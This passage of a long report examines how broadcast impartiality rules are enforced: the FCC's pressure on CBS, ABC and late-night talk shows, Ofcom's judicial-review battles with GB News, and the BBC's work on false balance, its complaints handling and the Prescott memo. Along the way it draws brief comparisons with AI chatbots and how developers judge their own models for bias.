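The footage gave the accusation little support. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, reviewed all of it and concluded that CBS had used ordinary editorial discretion. The NAB (2025), the broadcasters' trade body, argued that the complaint did not properly allege that managers intended to mislead anyone. The NAB was describing the FCC's own test, though it has an obvious interest in that test being hard to meet.

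Meanwhile, CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for its takeover by Skydance, a media company. The FCC approved the deal in July 2025 without having to show that CBS had distorted anything. It relied on Skydance's promise to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to receive complaints of bias at CBS. Carr said that Skydance's measures could "root out the bias that has undermined trust in the national news media". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that the complaint against CBS had become a tool for extracting these terms. That is hard to prove, since Skydance may have had its own reasons to want changes at CBS, but Carr openly presented the promise as a remedy for bias.

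The choice of complaints to reopen also looks partisan. On a single day, FCC staff had rejected complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations' coverage of the 2024 election and a petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia. The FCC revived the other three cases immediately after Trump's inauguration, according to the MAD Project (2026), the advocacy group behind the Fox petition. The group's petition had relied on a Delaware court's finding that Fox News broadcast falsehoods about voting machines in the 2020 election. The staff had a reasonable basis for rejecting that argument, because the finding concerned a cable channel and the group had not shown that the Philadelphia station aired the same claims. But they had also rejected the CBS complaint for lack of evidence, and the FCC still revived it. In November 2026, the FCC was asking a court not to make it review the Fox case, according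 to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

### Talk shows and James Talarico

Conservatives had some reason to complain about late-night television. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. In that count, the shows had 31 Democratic guests and no elected Republicans between July and December 2025.

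On 21 January 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau announced that the 2006 decision covered only Leno's programme, which had ended. The Bureau said it had seen no evidence that any current talk show would qualify for the exemption, and it encouraged producers who wanted certainty to apply for a ruling. The announcement was staff guidance and changed no rule, but in practice a show that interviewed a candidate now had to offer time to the candidate's rivals, risk breaking the equal-time rule, or apply for a ruling and let the FCC examine its motives.

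The first well-known interview affected was one that Stephen Colbert, the host of CBS's *Late Show*, recorded with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. In February 2026 it appeared on YouTube, where the equal time rule does not apply, instead of on CBS. Colbert told viewers that the network's lawyers had kept it off the air. CBS said it had only warned that a broadcast could entitle Talarico's opponents to equal time, and had suggested ways to provide it. The FCC had not ruled on the interview.

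Talarico also appeared on *The View*, an ABC talk show that often criticises Trump. The FCC asked ABC's Houston station whether it had recorded the appearance in its public file, and whether *The View* was a genuine news interview programme. In March it directed the station to apply for a ruling, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*. ABC answered that the FCC had already ruled in the show's favour in 2002. The FCC's position is that an exemption covers a show only as it existed at the time of the application, so ABC could not simply rely on the old decision. By July, the FCC had received more than 77,000 public comments, according to Noveck (2026) in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*. The FCC does not appear to have ruled since.

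*The View* had already been booking fewer candidates since February, Tani (2026) reported in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. It hosted none in the months before the November elections, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). A rule that Congress wrote to give every candidate a chance to appear had led the programme to stop inviting them. ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel also interviewed Talarico, by then the Democratic nominee, and ABC put that interview on YouTube as well.

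The FCC addressed its January guidance to television, but Wiley's lawyers noted in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) that the same reasoning seemed to cover radio, where many of the best-known political hosts are conservatives. The contrast between late-night television and talk radio is a theme of Terry and Ugland's law review article, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026). A regulator troubled by a 31-to-0 count of guests on television would have reason to count radio guests too.

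### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licences

Kimmel had already been in trouble with the FCC in September 2025, after he commented in a monologue on the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Carr raised the possibility of revoking the licences of stations that carried the show, citing news distortion. Duke Law (2025) quotes the law professor Stuart Benjamin on why this would probably have failed: the news distortion policy applies to news programmes and needs outside evidence of intentional manipulation by a station's management or owners. Kimmel was a comedian giving his opinions. ABC still suspended the show for a time, without any finding against it.

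The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Kimmel joked about the president and the first lady. Trump told ABC to fire him. The next day, the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply to renew their licences by 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The licences did not expire until 2028 to 2031, so the review came two and a half to five years early by ABC's count (ABC, 2026). The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and had never demanded one for all of a network's own stations at once.

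The FCC said it was investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, involved unlawful discrimination. It does have rules against employment discrimination, and its investigation of Disney had begun before the joke. But the review soon extended to programming. Conservative groups asked the FCC to refuse the renewals because of ABC's alleged bias. In July ABC chose not to show a speech by Trump on its main network, and Carr said that this decision would count in the review (Rowe 2026, *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor in*). ABC did stream the speech on its digital news service, but its lawyers later told a court that it would not have done so without pressure from the FCC.

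Disney sued in August. The FCC argued that the court could not intervene yet because the agency had not refused any renewal. On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan rejected that argument and issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the review. She reasoned that because a station could lose its licence, the review itself could deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" from speaking. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and concluded that it was "no coincidence" that the review began a day after Trump's attack on Kimmel (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

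The injunction is provisional. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to win, but the FCC says that she misread the facts and the law and that it expects to win.

### The argument over abolition

Carr begins his defence with the argument from *Red Lion*, which the FCC still cites, that stations owe the public something in return for their frequencies. In its January guidance, the FCC described the equal time rule as a way to stop stations from "unfairly putting their thumbs on the scale" for a candidate. Cable channels and websites have no such duty, so a company can be partisan there. When ABC campaigned publicly for *The View*, Carr replied that the FCC would "follow the facts and the law wherever they take us" (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr’s FCC ABCs*).

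This is a reasonable defence of some public duties, and few people would defend a station that deliberately faked the news, but it is a weaker defence of how Carr has used the distortion policy. In June 2026 the FCC's own lawyers told a federal appeals court that the policy applies only where news staff have portrayed a significant event that never happened and was "acted out" at their request. Neither an edited interview with a real vice president nor a comedian's monologue fits that description.

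Some of the strongest opposition to the FCC's news distortion policy has come from the right. In November 2025 seven former FCC chairs and commissioners, five of them Republicans, petitioned the agency to repeal it. They included Mark Fowler, who led the FCC when it turned against the Fairness Doctrine, and Tom Wheeler, a Democrat who chaired it under President Obama. TheWrap's *7 Former FCC Commissioners Want 'News Distortion Policy' Rescinded* quotes Fowler's view that the government "has no legitimate role in un-biasing or balancing the media". Protect Democracy (2026) also argues for repeal, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court took the same position, and objecting that the policy's language is vague. The petitioners would keep a separate FCC rule against dangerous hoaxes.

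The Competitive Enterprise Institute also argues that the policy no longer covers much of what people watch. Streaming made up 46.4% of American television viewing in figures from August 2025, and broadcasting 19.1%. A station that wins its case still has to pay for its defence, as stations did under the Fairness Doctrine.

Carr publicly replied to the petition with "How about no", according to the blog Media Confidential (2025). The petitioners went to court to force a proper answer. In June 2026 FCC staff dismissed the petition without discussing its arguments, saying that no FCC rule provided for that type of petition. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal* (2026) that courts can review only decisions by the full commission, so a staff letter protected the policy from review. In September the appeals court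 declined to order the FCC to act (Radio Ink, *DC Circuit Won’t Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy*), and the policy remains in force.

### Influence without a ruling

The FCC told the appeals court that it did not need to step in, because any broadcaster harmed by a future misuse of the policy could challenge the FCC's order. But CBS's new owner accepted an ombudsman, ABC suspended Kimmel, and *The View* stopped inviting candidates, all without an order they could have challenged.

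Each company was weighing a small concession, such as dropping an interview, against the risk of losing a licence or a merger, which could cost it billions. If the standard is vague, the company's lawyers cannot promise that a programme is safe. The official who interprets the standard also controls the licence or the merger, so he or she can put pressure on the company without making a formal decision. The official may be better off not making one, since it would have to meet the legal test and survive an appeal. A government that buys AI models under a vague neutrality standard could have similar power over a developer that wants the contract.

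Stricter wording would only partly help. The distortion test was already strict, but it constrained the FCC's rulings, not its chairman's public statements. The equal time rule is more precise, and the pressure relied on its vaguest term, the "partisan purposes" that disqualify a talk show from the exemption.

How far the pressure spread is uncertain. Gomez says that station groups and local broadcasters across the country have asked her office which topics are now too risky to cover. She is a committed opponent of Carr and does not name the broadcasters, and stations that drop a subject seldom announce it. ABC's case is better documented because the company eventually fought the FCC. It got an injunction almost seven months after the FCC ordered the review and three weeks after the elections, too late to help any candidate whom *The View* might have interviewed.

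## Ofcom and GB News: enforcing due impartiality in Britain

Britain still requires radio and television companies to treat politics with due impartiality, a kind of rule that the United States abolished in 1987. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies that break the rule or revoke their licences. Its most disputed cases now concern GB News, a television and radio channel that launched in 2021 and hires serving politicians as presenters. Unlike the FCC, which obtained concessions from American networks without ruling against them, Ofcom made formal findings against GB News and had to defend them in court, where it lost in February 2025 and won in December 2026.

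### What "due" means

The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to ensure that broadcasters present the news with due impartiality. Section 320 of the Act also covers all programmes about "matters of political or industrial controversy" or current public policy, as Steven Barnett, a professor who advises Parliament on broadcasting, stresses in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026), an article for the Media Society. A talk show about asylum policy must therefore be impartial too, though it can achieve this differently from a news bulletin.

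Ofcom turned these duties into detailed rules in section five of its Broadcasting Code. Impartiality there means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time or represent every argument. The level of impartiality required also depends on the type of channel, what its audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Outside news programmes, presenters may give their own opinions, as long as other views are adequately represented.

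| Rule | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | News in any form | Due accuracy and due impartiality |
| 5.3 | News programmes | No politician as newsreader, interviewer or reporter, except where there is an exceptional editorial reason |
| 5.5 | Political controversy and current public policy | Due impartiality within one programme or across a series on the same channel |
| 5.11 and 5.12 | Major political matters, usually of national or international importance | A wide range of significant views, each with due weight, in every programme or in "clearly linked and timely" ones |

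The last two rules are the strictest. A British broadcaster that uses a second programme to balance the first on a major matter must link the two clearly, so that someone who saw only the first can find the second. The Fairness Doctrine allowed a station to put the balancing programme anywhere in its schedule.

Viewers can complain directly to Ofcom, though complaints about the BBC normally go to the BBC first. Ofcom first assesses whether the programme may have broken a rule. If so, it can open an investigation, ask the broadcaster for its side, and publish a decision. It can also impose sanctions for serious or repeated breaches. According to Prolific North's *GB News to challenge Ofcom Rishi Sunak 'People's Forum' impartiality ruling*, sanctions range from telling a channel not to repeat the material, through on-air corrections and fines, to suspending or revoking its licence. The broadcaster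 can then ask the High Court for a judicial review. The judge decides whether Ofcom understood its rules and applied them lawfully, rather than making a new judgment about whether the programme was biased.

### Jacob Rees-Mogg reads the news

In 2023 Jacob Rees-Mogg was a Conservative MP with his own GB News show, *State of the Nation*. On the 9 May edition, he read out a short announcement of the verdict in a civil rape trial of Donald Trump. On 13 June he briefly interviewed a correspondent for an update on a series of murders in Nottingham. In March 2024 Ofcom found that both editions had broken rules 5.1 and 5.3.

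The findings depended on who was speaking. Kevin Stanley, a blogger on media law who watched the coverage live, recalls in *A fine old mess* that nobody discussed or commented much on the announcements. Even then, he expected the case to be awkward for Ofcom (Stanley, 2026).

The Code bans politicians from presenting news programmes but lets them present current affairs. Ofcom's guidance described a current affairs programme as longer, with more discussion, analysis and guests. Ofcom had decided that *State of the Nation* was news for a few minutes and current affairs for the rest. Mrs Justice Collins Rice found this hard to reconcile with the guidance. Press Gazette reported that she asked how a programme could be "both at once" if Rees-Mogg was allowed to present one kind and not the other.

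The remaining rule, 5.1, covers news in any kind of programme. The judge accepted that a politician reading the news was relevant to impartiality, but held that it was not enough to prove a breach. *Christopher Knight and David Glen in GB News / Ofcom Judicial Review*, published by 11KBW, a barristers' chambers involved in the case, reports that she quashed both decisions. Ofcom would have had to consider the full context of each broadcast, including what Rees-Mogg said and how he said it.

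Ofcom had never before lost such a case, according to the BBC's *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*. It did not appeal, and it withdrew further decisions against GB News that had the same weakness. The channel's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, called the judgment a vindication of GB News as the "fearless defender of Free Speech in the United Kingdom".

Like the American equal time rule, a ban on politicians as newsreaders depends on a hard question, in this case which programmes are news. Nobody has to judge what the politicians say, but a channel can avoid the ban by putting its news inside a discussion programme.

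GB News appears to do this on a large scale. Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, and Stewart Purvis, a former executive at Ofcom and the news company ITN, analysed a week of the channel's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. Banatvala, who wrote the original Code, believes Ofcom has created a false distinction between news and current affairs, according to *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026).

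The count is good evidence that the ban on politicians now covers very little of what GB News shows in the evening, but it is not evidence that the programmes were one-sided, because a programme can discuss the day's news with a fair range of guests. The "current affairs" label affects only who may present a programme, and the impartiality rules still apply.

Ofcom consulted on tightening the ban and issued updated guidance in 2025, but politicians can still host current affairs shows. Barnett writes that "nothing really happened". Outside the UK, only the regulators in Iceland and Malta reported serving politicians who present news or current affairs, according to evidence the think tank Demos gathered from 37 media regulators.

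### Rishi Sunak and the missing second programme

On 12 February 2024, GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, an hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak answered questions from a studio audience. A general election was widely expected within the year. Ofcom received 547 complaints and opened an investigation three days after the broadcast, according to The Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*.

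Ofcom treated the government's record and policies as major political matters, so the strictest rules applied. It found that neither the programme nor any clearly linked programme had included a wide enough range of significant views. Sunak therefore had what Ofcom called a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election. In October 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000, citing a serious and repeated breach.

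The channel's supporters saw the programme differently. *Ofcom's vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (spiked, 2025) describes an audience of sceptical voters who "grilled" the prime minister. Audience questions can embarrass a politician, but they differ from opposing views because the politician gets to answer them and usually has the last word. A voter who asks why hospital waiting lists have grown, for example, has not told viewers what another party would do about them.

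GB News's main defence was that Sunak's programme was the first of a series. It said it had been arranging an equivalent hour with the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, and that Labour put the plan on hold when Ofcom announced its investigation. In the channel's view, Ofcom had caused the imbalance that it then punished. GB News described the arrangements as "well-advanced", but spiked wrote that Starmer had declined an invitation. Press Gazette reported that the channel had not publicly announced the Starmer programme when Sunak's aired.

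Mrs Justice Collins Rice, who had ruled for GB News in 2025, ruled against it on 4 December 2026. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes her finding that "there was no plan B", which meant that GB News had failed to achieve due impartiality. If balance depended on a guest who might withdraw, GB News needed another way to provide it, so she did not need to establish whether Starmer would have come.

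Under this reasoning, due impartiality depends on what viewers receive. GB News would have broken the rule even if it had planned the second programme in good faith. Without the plan B requirement, an opposition party could unfairly put a broadcaster in breach by turning down an invitation. A broadcaster can protect itself by booking other critics, or by having its presenter put the opposition's case to the guest.

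The judge also considered whether Ofcom had weighed the circumstances properly. The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026) quotes a summary of the ruling, in which the court relied on the approaching election, the "high profile open party-political platform" given to Sunak, and too few alternative views in that programme or any follow-up. The court also cited Ofcom's duty to protect viewers' right to impartial broadcasting. The same interview might have been acceptable with a less prominent guest, or if a programme with Sunak's opponents had followed. The judge found no arguable case against the fine and refused GB News permission to challenge it.

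GB News has the stronger case on one point. Ofcom opened its investigation after three days without first asking the channel what else it had planned, although the Code allows a later programme to restore the balance. But opening an investigation did not mean Ofcom had found a breach, and GB News had three months before Ofcom announced in May 2024 that the programme had broken the rules.

Frangopoulos said the company was considering an appeal. He promised to bring the format back in 2027, pointing out that Ofcom and the court had accepted that it could comply with the Code.

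The case took almost 34 months from broadcast to judgment. In that time Britain held the election and changed prime minister twice. Like ABC's injunction in the United States, the ruling came too late for the voters it was meant to protect, although it will guide broadcasters at the next election.

### One interview in two programmes

On 15 November 2025, GB News showed Beverley Turner's interview with President Trump in two programmes, *The Late Show Live* and *The Weekend*. The Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, accused the channel of failing to challenge false claims about climate change, Islam and immigration (Left Foot Forward, *Ofcom's former chair faces backlash after defending GB News*, 2026).

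Ofcom assessed *The Late Show Live* and announced on 9 February 2026 that it would not investigate. On 24 April it opened an investigation into *The Weekend*, and the investigation became public in May. The two decisions are consistent because the rules apply to a whole programme, so whether the same recording complies could depend on whether guests dispute it afterwards.

The delay is harder to defend. Ofcom aims to assess complaints within 15 working days. It received the complaint about *The Weekend* on 11 December 2025 but took more than four months to open the case, partly because it had assumed that the complaint was about the other programme. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs that the response had been "pretty quick". She also told them that Ofcom had investigated the first programme, when it had only assessed it. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that questioned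 Dawes, asked for a correction in a letter of 27 October (House of Commons, *Work of Ofcom evidence session*, 2026). A week earlier, eleven months after the broadcast, Dawes had said that Ofcom was still investigating *The Weekend*. Ofcom does not appear to have published a decision since.

Some critics object to the investigation itself. In *British Ofcom Investigates Airing of Trump Interview Calling Climate Change a "Hoax"*, the American law professor Jonathan Turley (2026) calls Ofcom part of a "British censorship system". An American regulator would have great difficulty justifying such a case under the First Amendment. But Ofcom can enforce its rules without deciding that viewers should not have heard Trump's opinion. The rules allow a channel to broadcast it if other significant views also get due weight, which the interviewer can provide by raising them.

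### Is Ofcom too lenient?

Mortimer reports that Banatvala accuses Ofcom of taking a "two tier" approach to GB News. According to Barnett, one MP after another criticised Ofcom in a parliamentary debate in late October 2026, above all for its inaction on broadcasting standards. Someone would have to look at the programmes that Ofcom did not investigate to find out whether these critics are right.

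The New World magazine had 20 journalists assess 15 hours of GB News's prime-time shows and the Trump interview for *How GB News gets away with it*, with two reviewers for each programme. They found "numerous glaring breaches of impartiality". Using two reviewers was a sensible precaution, but the journalists all knew which channel they were watching, and the magazine was already campaigning against it. The test would have been more convincing if they had also scored a rival channel's programmes, ideally from transcripts with the names removed.

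The magazine makes a better point about complaints. It found that almost nobody complains about GB News's main evening shows, and suggests that the audience is comfortable with them. In one presenter's poll, 97% of viewers agreed with Trump that Europe had become "unrecognisable". A regulator that waits for complaints will hear little about slant that the audience likes. A complaints system for chatbots would have the same problem, because a user who gets a sycophantic answer has no reason to report it.

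Ofcom replies that it treats all channels alike. It told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that it investigates "without fear or favour", Press Gazette reported. Its leaders also argue that they must protect freedom of expression. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in June 2026, told MPs that this duty makes enforcement "a balancing act".

Barnett considers the conflict "phoney". European human rights law lets a state restrict expression where this is "necessary in a democratic society", and British courts have accepted that impartiality rules can meet that test. He is right about the principle, but Ofcom still has to justify each decision. After its victory in 2025, GB News declared that Ofcom had breached human rights law as well as its own Code. The two claims are connected, because a restriction on speech must have a proper basis in law, and a regulator that misreads its rules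 lacks one. Freedom of expression is therefore a good reason for Ofcom to be precise about what its rules forbid, but not much of a reason to leave a clear breach alone.

GB News argues more broadly that it represents people whom other broadcasters neglect. Lord Grade, who chaired Ofcom until April 2026, largely agrees. *GB News critics want to limit free speech to metropolitan liberal elite* (Starkey, 2026), an article on the channel's own website, reports that he welcomed its arrival in the name of "plurality". *Ex-Ofcom boss praises GB News for reflecting 'agenda of the majority'* (Tomlinson, 2026), on the same site, reports his view that the BBC had not adequately covered some of the issues GB News does. He also insisted that GB News must follow the same rules as everyone else. These views are compatible, because a channel can choose neglected subjects and still let its guests disagree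 about them.

Ofcom faces political pressure from several directions. Boris Johnson's Conservative government appointed Grade, who rejoined the Conservative group in the Lords after leaving Ofcom. A Labour government chose Cheshire, who promised beforehand to make GB News's impartiality an immediate priority (Olsson, 2026, *Government's choice for Ofcom chair raises concerns over GB News impartiality*). Ministers now say they are exploring what to do about MPs who present programmes on the channel. The best known is Nigel Farage of Reform UK, one of Labour's rivals.

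Labour ministers may sincerely want the law enforced, but they would also benefit if a rival politician lost his television show. The American experience with the FCC is a reason to worry about that motive. So far, Cheshire has not behaved like a government agent. Within five months of his appointment, he defended Ofcom's restraint to MPs who wanted tougher action.

### Balance within a channel or across the market

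At the same hearing, on 20 October 2026, the Labour MP Rupa Huq told Cheshire that the public thought Ofcom was letting GB News "get away with it", and mentioned Purvis's criticisms. Cheshire replied that he would encourage Purvis and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, to set up a left-wing version of GB News.

The Code requires each broadcaster to balance its own programmes. Under the suggestion, one partisan channel could make up for another, so only British television as a whole would need to be balanced, however one-sided each channel was. Andrew Neil, GB News's former chairman, had already wondered whether Ofcom was thinking this way. In 2024 he told peers that it might have given GB News "a bit more leeway" because other broadcasters were in the centre or on the centre-left.

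There are serious arguments for judging impartiality across the whole market rather than channel by channel. Viewers can change channels, and most people know roughly what they will get from GB News. An openly partisan channel may mislead them less than one that hides its preferences behind a neutral tone. Britain has never required its newspapers to be impartial, and readers can choose between left-wing and right-wing ones. A market-wide test would also spare Ofcom from counting guests and judging interviews, which was much of the work that made the Fairness Doctrine so laborious.

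But Parliament enacted a different test. The Act places the duty on the provider of each service, and the Code lets a broadcaster spread balance across a series only within the same service. Barnett cites the talk radio station LBC as an example of the flexibility this permits, because its schedule as a whole has been even-handed. A left-wing GB News would be no more lawful than a right-wing one. Rusbridger makes this point satirically in *GB News is allowed to promote Reform*, accepting the offer and proposing a channel called GB Woke, with the Green Party leader in Farage's slot.

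The High Court took a much stricter view in *RT v Ofcom* (2020), when the Russian news channel RT challenged a sanction for breaking the impartiality rules. A market-wide test would have suited RT, which arguably added a missing view because hardly any other British channel shared the Russian government's outlook. The court rejected the challenge and held, in the passage Barnett quotes, that letting a broadcaster avoid due impartiality "even for one programme" would "severely harm the quality of political discourse".

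That is a strong claim, and partisan newspapers suggest that political debate can survive some one-sided sources. The court's position is more persuasive as a point about audiences. Viewers get both sides from two opposed channels only if they watch both, and people who enjoy one are probably the least likely to watch the other. A sycophantic chatbot has the same defect, because its answers can be balanced on average while each user hears mostly their own side.

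A market-wide standard would also be very hard to enforce. If television as a whole leaned to the right, no single company would have broken a rule, and Ofcom could not order anyone to start and pay for a left-wing channel. It would also struggle to tell when the market was balanced, because it would have to decide how much a large channel should count against several small ones. Anyone who relied on a range of partisan AI models to cancel one another out would face the same difficulty. In the Sunak case, by contrast, Ofcom could name the programme, the missing views and the company that had failed to include them.

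## The BBC: due weight, false balance and judging one's own case

The BBC, Britain's publicly funded broadcaster, must meet the same standard of due impartiality as GB News, but the BBC is normally the first to judge complaints about its own programmes. That arrangement looked bad in November 2025, when a leak revealed that senior BBC executives had known for months about a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump. The BBC had also spent years working on the problem of false balance, where treating two sides of an argument equally misleads people because only one side has the evidence.

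### Climate change and false balance

The BBC Trust, the BBC's governing body, commissioned Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, to assess the BBC's science coverage, and published his assessment in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). Chemistry World reported that Jones thought most of the output was good, but that the BBC gave a platform to marginal opinions with little scientific merit. He considered its climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage*).

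False balance means presenting two positions as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose 97 of every 100 specialists agree on something, and a producer invites one from each side to debate it. The producer has treated the guests equally, but a listener new to the subject will probably conclude that the experts are divided. Jones recommended due weight instead, giving each view the prominence that its evidence and support warrant.

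The BBC was slow to change. In February 2014 *Today*, its main morning radio programme, interviewed the climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins alongside Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a group sceptical of climate policy. Lawson said there had been no global warming for 15 years, and the presenter, Justin Webb, did not correct him. A complainant quoted in CCCEP's *Response to decision by BBC Editorial Complaints Unit* believed *Today* had invited Lawson to "balance" Hoskins. The BBC at first defended the interview, but its complaints unit later found against the programme. Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* that Jones had accused BBC News of ignoring his findings.

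A committee of MPs also criticised the BBC for giving opinion and scientific fact the same weight. Nicholas Robin, writing for a London School of Economics blog, attributed this to the BBC's wish to avoid accusations of left-wing bias as it approached a renewal of its Charter, the document that sets out how it is run and funded. That motive is plausible, though hard to prove. Inviting a sceptic helps a broadcaster look fair, but it leaves some listeners misinformed.

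In August 2017 *Today* invited Lawson back to respond to an interview with the climate campaigner Al Gore. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2017) records that Webb was again the presenter. Lawson falsely claimed that "official figures" showed average world temperatures had "slightly declined", and nobody challenged him on air. BBC News' *BBC wrong to not challenge climate sceptic Lord Lawson* reports that the complaints unit ruled the BBC had breached its guidelines on accuracy and impartiality. Bob Ward (2017), a climate policy specialist who had complained, replied that he welcomed the finding but was dissatisfied with what the BBC proposed to do about it.

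Two other complainants took the case to Ofcom, which had begun regulating the BBC's standards that year. In April 2018 Ofcom recorded its first breach of the Broadcasting Code by the BBC (RadioToday, *BBC Radio 4 gets first BBC Ofcom code breach*). It told The Independent that the programme "was not duly accurate" and that it was concerned to see a second such incident there. Ofcom's reasoning, quoted by Press Gazette, was that Webb should have been prepared to challenge Lawson and supply context, but it did not object to the invitation itself.

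In September 2018 Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, sent journalists a four-page guide to climate coverage. Hickman (2018) revealed it in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. Under the guide, journalists did not have to include "outright deniers of climate change" to be impartial, just as a football report did not need someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2-0, because "the referee has spoken." Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change, or what governments should do about it. Unsworth also offered all editorial staff an hour's training, including on which misconceptions to challenge, according to iMediaEthics' *BBC Shares Climate Change Guidance*.

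### Who decides what is settled?

The football comparison is incomplete because both teams know who the referee is before the match, while the BBC had to choose one for climate science. It chose the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. That choice is easy to defend because the panel's reports draw on thousands of studies and many independent lines of evidence. But most political disputes have no equivalent body. An editor who wants to know whether immigration lowers wages, or how many eligible voters lack photo identification, will find studies that disagree and no panel to weigh them.

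Expert bodies also make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, a position it later had to abandon. A broadcaster that treated the question as settled would have excluded the scientists who turned out to be right. Excluding a minority that is right can be worse than misleading people for a while by giving a mistaken one too much attention, because it shuts out the people most likely to correct the mistake.

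The best defence against both errors is to keep the settled claim narrow. It is settled that humans are warming the planet, but it doesn't follow that a country should tax flights, because that also depends on costs, alternatives and who should pay. The 2018 guide made this distinction, but an editor who is confident about the science can easily forget it and become equally confident about a policy.

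Someone still has to decide how much attention each view deserves, and the principle of due weight cannot make that person neutral. OpenAI promises to give each view attention according to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, which relies on the same kind of judgement. Whoever makes such judgements can at least publish them with reasons, so that critics know what to dispute. The BBC, however, sent its climate guide only to its own staff.

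### How the BBC judges complaints about itself

A viewer who thinks a BBC programme was biased writes first to BBC Audience Services, which aims to reply within 10 working days. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the viewer can go to the Executive Complaints Unit (ECU), the BBC department that ruled on Lawson's interviews. The viewer can normally appeal to Ofcom only after the ECU has given the BBC's final answer.

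Few complaints get that far. In the fortnight to 5 April 2026, the BBC (2026) received 5,812 complaints and the ECU made 14 findings. The complaints it upheld included some about a racial slur in the BBC's broadcast of the BAFTA Film Awards. In the fortnight to 14 June, the BBC received 8,882 complaints and published findings that included the rejection of nine complaints of bias towards the party Reform UK.

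Ofcom received 1,648 complaints about BBC programmes in the year to March 2026. It sent back 1,486 because the complainants had not finished the BBC's own complaints process. It assessed the other 162 and took none further. It did sanction the BBC once that year, over a documentary about Gaza that had not disclosed that its young narrator's father was an official in the Hamas-run government.

The zero could mean that the BBC handled all 162 complaints correctly, or that Ofcom was reluctant to overrule it. The figures also leave out everyone who gave up along the way. The UK government's 2024 *BBC Mid Term Review* found that the BBC's complaints handling needed material improvement, and proposed that Ofcom check a sample of the ECU's decisions.

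In July 2026, Ofcom adopted a protocol under which it will review a random 25% of the ECU decisions that complainants did not refer to it (Ofcom, 2026). It can open an investigation if it thinks the ECU may have missed a breach. Previously, a wrong ECU decision reached Ofcom only if the complainant persisted. Random sampling removes the need for that, but it doesn't cover complaints that ended with Audience Services or slant that nobody complained about.

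The ECU is willing to find against the BBC. It did so over both Lawson interviews, in the second case before Ofcom did. Ofcom mainly added a finding from someone the BBC does not employ. AI developers that score their own models for bias have at most an equivalent of the ECU.

### The Prescott memo

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as an outside adviser to the BBC board committee that oversees editorial standards. After leaving in June 2025, he sent the board a 19-page memo about failings he thought the BBC had not addressed, including in its coverage of transgender issues and in BBC Arabic's reporting on Gaza. The *Daily Telegraph* obtained the memo and began publishing its contents in early November.

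The most damaging part concerned *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a *Panorama* documentary that the BBC broadcast a week before the 2024 US election. It included a 12-second clip of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that joined remarks made nearly 55 minutes apart, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). In the clip, Trump seemed to tell his supporters that he would walk with them to the Capitol and that they would "fight like hell". The programme left out his call to protest "peacefully and patriotically".

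David Grossman, an internal BBC adviser, had already criticised the edit in a review of the BBC's election coverage. The standards committee discussed his review in January and May 2025. Its members included Tim Davie, the director-general, and Deborah Turness, the chief executive of BBC News, so the two executives in charge of the BBC's journalism were helping to decide whether it needed correcting. The BBC took no formal action until the leak.

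Davie and Turness resigned on 9 November. The next day Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, accepted in a letter to MPs that there had been editorial failings, according to a government statement to the House of Commons reproduced in Westminster Brief's *BBC leadership*. Shah apologised for the edit but said Prescott had given an incomplete account of what the BBC had done about the problems. Turness wrote in her resignation statement that allegations of institutional bias at BBC News were wrong.

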